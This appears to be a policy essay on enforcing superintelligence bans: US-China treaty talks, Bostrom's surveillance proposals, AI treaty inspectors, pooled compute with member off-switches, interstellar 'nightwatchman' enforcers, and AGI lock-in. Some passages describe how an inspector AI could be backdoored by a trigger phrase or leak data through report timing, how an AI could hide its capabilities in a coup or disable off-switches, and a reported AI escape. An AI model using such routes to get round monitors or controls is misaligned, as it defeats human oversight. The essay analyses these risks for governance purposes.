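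This reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners, since two governments that watch each other are safer than a handful of people whom nobody can check. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the world would then live under intrusive controls for a long time to prevent something that was not imminent. The draft also gives few of the promised safeguards to people outside the two leading governments. A larger Council, votes for other members and independent courts for accused researchers would help, though each would slow decisions.

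### What governments were willing to discuss in late 2026

The authors do not expect governments to sign soon, so they sketch a path that starts with small steps. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, for example against AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and begin to track chips. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that.

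Some of the early steps have begun. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel would help governments tell each other about incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July, but would not limit the models that cause them.

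Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" in a speech in New York on 10 November. The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The dialogue was meant to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

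Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves whatever the machine suggests might still satisfy its wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make.

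Outside government, calls for stronger measures have grown. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it, according to the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued for a slower pace. This is a much smaller demand than the MIRI draft, since companies could keep building more capable models. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

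Neither government has committed to any limit on training. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI needs watching, but he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. That sounds closer to the draft, but China gives up little by saying it, because a halt would take away the American lead. The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

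Scher and his co-authors believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Bessent's public statements suggest that Washington is more worried about China getting ahead, which in June he called the biggest American risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that fears losing the race more than losing control of the technology will see the draft as a way to lose the race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will have to decide whether to extend a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

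## AI systems as inspectors and enforcers

The draft treaty does not restrict personal computers, and its inspectors would have little chance of finding a banned idea in a student's notebook. AI systems could monitor compliance far more closely because they can read millions of logs and camera feeds at once. It may be possible to build one that keeps only records of violations. But an AI that can enforce a rule on everyone gives great power to whoever controls it, and it might keep enforcing the rule long after people have changed their minds.

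### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists would have tried to keep the method secret, but others would have rediscovered it. No government could have collected all the world's glass and metal, so people would eventually have started blowing up cities.

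His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

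The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, because their L in the cheater's calculation is close to zero. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 of them in the world, and police who stopped 99.9 percent would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore wants "preventive policing" good enough to stop practically every attempt before it succeeds.

Policing individuals would not stop governments. A new weapon might reward whichever state struck first, and better control over its own citizens could make a state more dangerous to others. Bostrom's second remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. He notes that this alone would not require a world government, because a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency could also do it.

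*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises two objections to Bostrom's argument: few people want a global catastrophe, and we need not assume that technology will keep developing. The number of people who want a catastrophe matters a great deal. If it is one in 100 million, there are only 80 of them, and police who stopped 99 percent would miss fewer than one on average. The second objection is in effect a case for technology embargoes, since a ban on the dangerous research would prevent the catastrophic technology from being discovered. But somebody would have to know which research to ban before anyone had made the discovery. Bostrom recommends some narrower restrictions, such as letting a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines to everybody, but these protect only against dangers that people have already thought of.

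### The freedom tag

To show what very effective policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone having to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Encryption offers no protection, because the cameras record what the wearer types. The system could in principle detect forbidden AI research done with pencil and paper, if the software could interpret the research well enough.

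Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the scheme would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The price is an assumption, and it leaves very little money for human labour. At $20 an hour, $140 pays for seven hours of watching per person each year, so AI would have to do nearly all of it. The number of officers needed also depends on the AI's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the scheme would need about 330,000 full-time officers. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once a day, the scheme would need about 120 million.

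Bostrom doesn't recommend the scheme or offer an overall judgement. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, but he warns that the same tools could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently.

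Such a system would also take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom warns that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody may later switch it on. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the risk if the alternative is a reckless one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but the careful builders may not be in charge when the crisis comes, and a government that panics would then have a finished system to use.

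He proposes to limit the danger through "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. The same idea could help with inspections between countries.

### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector might be able to forget what it saw in a secret laboratory, which a human inspector cannot do. Suppose two countries agree to ban automated AI research above a certain scale. They jointly design an AI system, and each installs a copy in the other's data centres and laboratories. The system reads the code, follows the experiments and questions the staff. At an agreed time it reports either "rule kept" or "rule broken", and the hosts then erase its memory.

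Britain and Norway have built a much simpler device of this kind for inspecting nuclear warheads. It measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light. Such a device can check a physical quantity that both sides have defined in advance. An AI inspector might also be able to judge what people are working on and why, such as whether a fermenter is for vaccines or germ weapons, or whether a chip is running a model for customers or helping to improve the next one.

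Before either country relied on the inspector's answer, both would need to know several things about it.

| What has to be true | Who needs to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector reveals only its verdict | The host | The host's guards control its only output |
| It keeps nothing afterwards | The host | The host keeps or destroys the machine |
| It runs the agreed program on untampered hardware | Both | Cryptographic commitments, and spare machines to take apart |
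| It sees the real site and not a staged one | The other country | Jointly built sensors and surprise checks |
| It recognises violations and reports them honestly | Both | Tests, which cannot cover every case |

Leaks are the easiest of these to limit. Even an inspector that reports only yes or no can leak information through the timing of its reports. If it reports once a day and can choose the second, each report can carry about 16 extra bits, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 16 days. Requiring it to report at exactly noon removes this channel, and guards can enforce that rule without understanding the AI.

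Tampering with the hardware is harder to rule out, but random selection helps. If the two countries build twenty machines and choose one at random to install, someone who has tampered with a single machine has only a 5 percent chance of seeing it installed. Each country can take apart some of the remaining machines, so tampering with more machines increases the risk of discovery.

Nobody knows how to verify that an AI inspector is honest. A cryptographic commitment proves that the machine is running the agreed weights, but researchers cannot yet tell from the weights how the model will behave. An engineer from one country could have trained the inspector to overlook violations whenever a certain harmless-looking phrase appears in a log, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never discover this. Mathematicians can prove that some programs meet their specifications exactly,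 but nobody has an exact specification of "research that would make AI more capable". Developers also cannot guarantee that an AI system will stay within its assignment, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed.

The host wants to study an AI inspector thoroughly before trusting it in a secret laboratory, preferably with its own copy. But the host could use that copy to practise deceiving the inspector. If one disguise in 100,000 works and the host can automatically try a million, it will find about ten working disguises. The two countries could instead study the inspector together in a neutral building and let no copies out, but the host would then have to trust a system it had examined only briefly.

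For now, it would be safer to use an AI inspector only to raise an alarm that prompts a visit by human inspectors. A false alarm would then waste some time and perhaps expose a few secrets. If the AI's report of a violation automatically triggered sanctions or an attack, anyone who secretly controlled the AI could have an innocent country punished.

### Pooled compute with many off-switches

Even if an inspector is reliable, someone still has to act on its findings. The draft treaty gives most of that power to the United States and China. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal aimed mainly at European governments, would spread it much more widely.

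It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's frontier AI chips at a few guarded sites and run all AI research above a certain size. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of former enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. Countries would use the organisation's AI through monitored connections, and their shares would depend partly on population and need. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. It would return some of the chips to national control once conditions were more stable.

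The organisation could punish a country by cutting off its access, first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher measures would need more votes. But member states would have powers that the organisation could not take away. Around 30 percent of them acting together (the proposal leaves the exact share open) could remotely switch off chips belonging to the organisation or to a country that had kept its own. As a last resort, a single state could bomb a data centre. In theory, this extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction from the superpowers to every state, along with its advice to build data centres far from cities.

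### Capture or deadlock

If the organisation has twenty members and any six can switch off its chips, anyone trying to prevent a shutdown would have to win over fifteen of them. This protects much better against an open takeover than the draft treaty does, because the treaty lets either superpower block action against itself.

The members could stop a hidden takeover only if they noticed it before the organisation became strong enough to ignore them. That could be hard, because the organisation's staff and AI systems would know far more about its work than the members did. They could hide what their models were able to do, as in the AI-enabled coups that Forethought describes. The organisation could also disable the switches. If chips turn off only when they receive a signal, anyone who controls the building can try to block it. Chips whose licences expire unless fifteen members consent to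 each renewal would be safer, because blocking the signal would shut them down.

Bombing does not depend on any switch, but few countries have missiles that could reach a distant, defended site, so in practice only a handful of military powers would hold this last check. They might lose it too if the organisation used its AI to build good air defences, which would probably be among the defences it was meant to develop.

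The switches create a risk of deadlock, because if six members can stop the work, they can also refuse to let it resume. If each of the twenty had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting a halt in a given year, six or more would want one about once in ninety years. If the chance were 20 percent, it would happen about one year in five. But governments do not decide independently, and a great power with five dependent allies would always have the six votes it needed. It could threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted a larger share of the chips.

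The harm done by a halt depends on what it stops. Halting training loses little except time, and the proposal is meant to make it easy. A halt that also switched off the AI running hospitals and power stations would do immediate harm, so members would hesitate to order one even when they had good reason. It would make sense to let a minority of members stop training but require a majority to stop models already in use. However, this would weaken the protection against capture, because a captured organisation could still do a great deal of damage with existing models.

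The larger obstacle is getting the United States and China to join, since each would have to let six smaller countries turn off its best AI. According to the proposal, no country would have a rational reason to defect, because members would share the benefits and the organisation would have far more chips than any defector. That may be true once everyone has joined, but a country that expects to win the AI race has reason to stay out. To persuade such countries, under the plan, France, Britain and other European countries would announce in advance which AI projects they would regard as a threat, and respond with steps that could eventually include missile strikes, even against an ally. The plan's author is unsure whether this approach would do more good than harm.

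### Rules between the stars

All these schemes for Earth assume that news of a breach reaches an enforcer in time. Settlements around different stars are an extreme case where that assumption fails. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a report from there takes 4.2 years to arrive, and an order sent back takes just as long. The settlement would therefore receive no response for about eight and a half years after the breach, during which its industry would grow some 360-fold if it doubled every year. An enforcement ship sent when the report arrived, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would take another 42 years to reach the settlement.

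Historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia. A message from the nearest star would take 17 times as long. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the problem to other galaxies, from which a report would take millions of years to arrive. Neighbours would also have little reason to take on the burden of punishing an aggressor, and might strengthen their own defences instead.

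Good defences would let each settlement live in peace, but they would also protect one that was doing something terrible. Forethought worries about settlements that burn up whole stars' worth of energy racing to claim resources, or that create suffering on an enormous scale. Its most extreme example is vacuum decay, a change in the structure of empty space that would destroy all matter it reached and spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it. Nobody knows whether triggering it is physically possible, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could do so deliberately.

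With enough settlements, even rare disasters become likely. Billions of galaxies with millions of settled star systems each would make at least 10¹⁵ systems. If only one in a billion went badly wrong, that would still be a million of them.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce basic rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would forbid settlers to seize others' resources, create astronomical suffering or risk destroying the universe. It could also enforce contracts between settlers at different stars, who otherwise couldn't quickly find out whether a partner was cheating, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

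To do this, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its settlement. It would monitor heavy industry and large computers, and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would also put a copy of itself on every departing probe, except slow probes and those that could not reproduce, which would be fairly harmless. Enforcement would then spread as fast as settlement.

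Space probes have to carry their AI enforcers, or "nightwatchmen", from launch. Suppose a probe leaves without one at half the speed of light, and a nightwatchman follows ten years later at 60 percent of light speed. The nightwatchman catches up after 50 years of travel, 30 light years from Earth. If the probe has settled a few stars by then, those settlements may be too strong for the nightwatchman to overpower. Forethought therefore suggests delaying expansion until people have decided on the rules and know which dangers the nightwatchmen have to prevent.

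The system would also have to be almost perfectly reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. To keep expected failures to 0.01 across 10¹⁵ systems, each nightwatchman could have a lifetime chance of failure of only one in 10¹⁷. Testing could not establish this, because it would take more than 10¹⁷ trials without a failure. Reliability this high would require mathematical proof, backed by spare systems and error correction.

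### The objections to the nightwatchman

A shared flaw could affect every settlement at once, because each nightwatchman would be stronger than everyone around it. Engineers could use different designs, but that raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 percent chance that every nightwatchman fails. With a hundred independent designs, each used in a hundredth of the settlements, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the flaw. Using many designs is therefore better than using one for protecting against local cruelty, but not for preventing harm that one settlement could do to the whole universe.

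The surveillance would also make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Forethought replies that the nightwatchman would leave settlers free in everything else, and would need to watch large industrial sites rather than every person. The nightwatchman might accept some tax evasion but watch very strictly for attempts to cause vacuum decay. This reply is more convincing for bans on probes and superweapons than for a ban on causing suffering. If the victims are digital minds, the nightwatchman needs a theory of which systems can feel to judge whether they are suffering, and it has to look inside computers, so even a short list of prohibitions can require very broad powers of inspection.

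Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent a settlement from creating enormous suffering, one of the dangers the nightwatchmen are meant to stop.

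The rules could be wrong from the start. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change may block moral and scientific progress, while rogue settlements will find a way round rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, for instance after a vote. In a region that extends 100 light years from Earth, collecting the ballots would take a century and announcing the result would take another. Anyone who could forge an update could also command every nightwatchman that received it.

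Forethought agrees that no government should have such power today, because tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It supports the scheme only if the AI can be proven to enforce nothing beyond the narrow code, which it expects will eventually be possible. Otherwise, it would probably oppose the scheme. The AI inspector poses the same difficulty, but a mistake here would have much greater consequences, because settlers could not remove a nightwatchman designed to be stronger than they are, as two countries can unplug an inspector they distrust.

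### Rules that outlast their makers

Most rules eventually lapse or change. Rulers die, their successors want other things, officials stop obeying, and revolutions or foreign armies overthrow governments. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution run by AI could then pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

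An AI enforcer would first have to preserve the rule. Digital copies can be exact, and an institution can keep many of them and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each of nine copies has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks. If the errors are independent, a majority of the copies will be corrupted only about once in 80 million checks, and adding copies makes this rarer.

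The text of a rule does not settle new cases by itself, as constitutional courts have found. The institution could also preserve AI systems that understand what the rule's writers meant, or even detailed computer simulations of the writers' brains, to consult in such cases. The AI systems that carried out the rule would not age. If one began to interpret the rule differently, others could notice and restore an earlier version of that system.

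Finally, the institution would need enough power to defeat anyone who wanted to replace it. Finnveden and his colleagues think this could happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that such an institution is technically feasible, assuming its builders have solved the alignment problem. An AI with subtly wrong goals could last just as long while enforcing something nobody had chosen.

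Claims about such long periods are necessarily speculative. *Weak point in most important century lock-in* criticizes its author's own essays on why this century may matter more than any other, calling their treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that it rested on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a detailed technical report. Riedel and two co-authors later supplied much of the missing argument, but nobody can test it against experience. For an embargo, a much shorter period would matter too, since an enforcer that lasted 200 years would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

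Error correction protects a mistaken rule as well as a good one. If legislators have a 2 percent chance each year of repealing a bad law, it lasts 50 years on average. Under an enforcer that nobody can overrule, it lasts as long as the enforcer does. Mistaken technology bans are especially likely to persist because they can prevent people from collecting evidence against the ban. If a government bans a line of research because of a groundless fear of catastrophe, it also bans the experiments that would disprove the fear.

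The founders could give the enforcer an expiry date, or require it to obey a procedure for changing its rules. Either would have to be in place before the enforcer became too strong to resist. An expiry date would end the ban even if people still needed it, and the fairness of a procedure for change depends on who can use it. If two governments wrote a procedure that required both to consent to any change, as in the draft treaty, an AI enforcer could preserve their veto after both governments no longer represented anyone.
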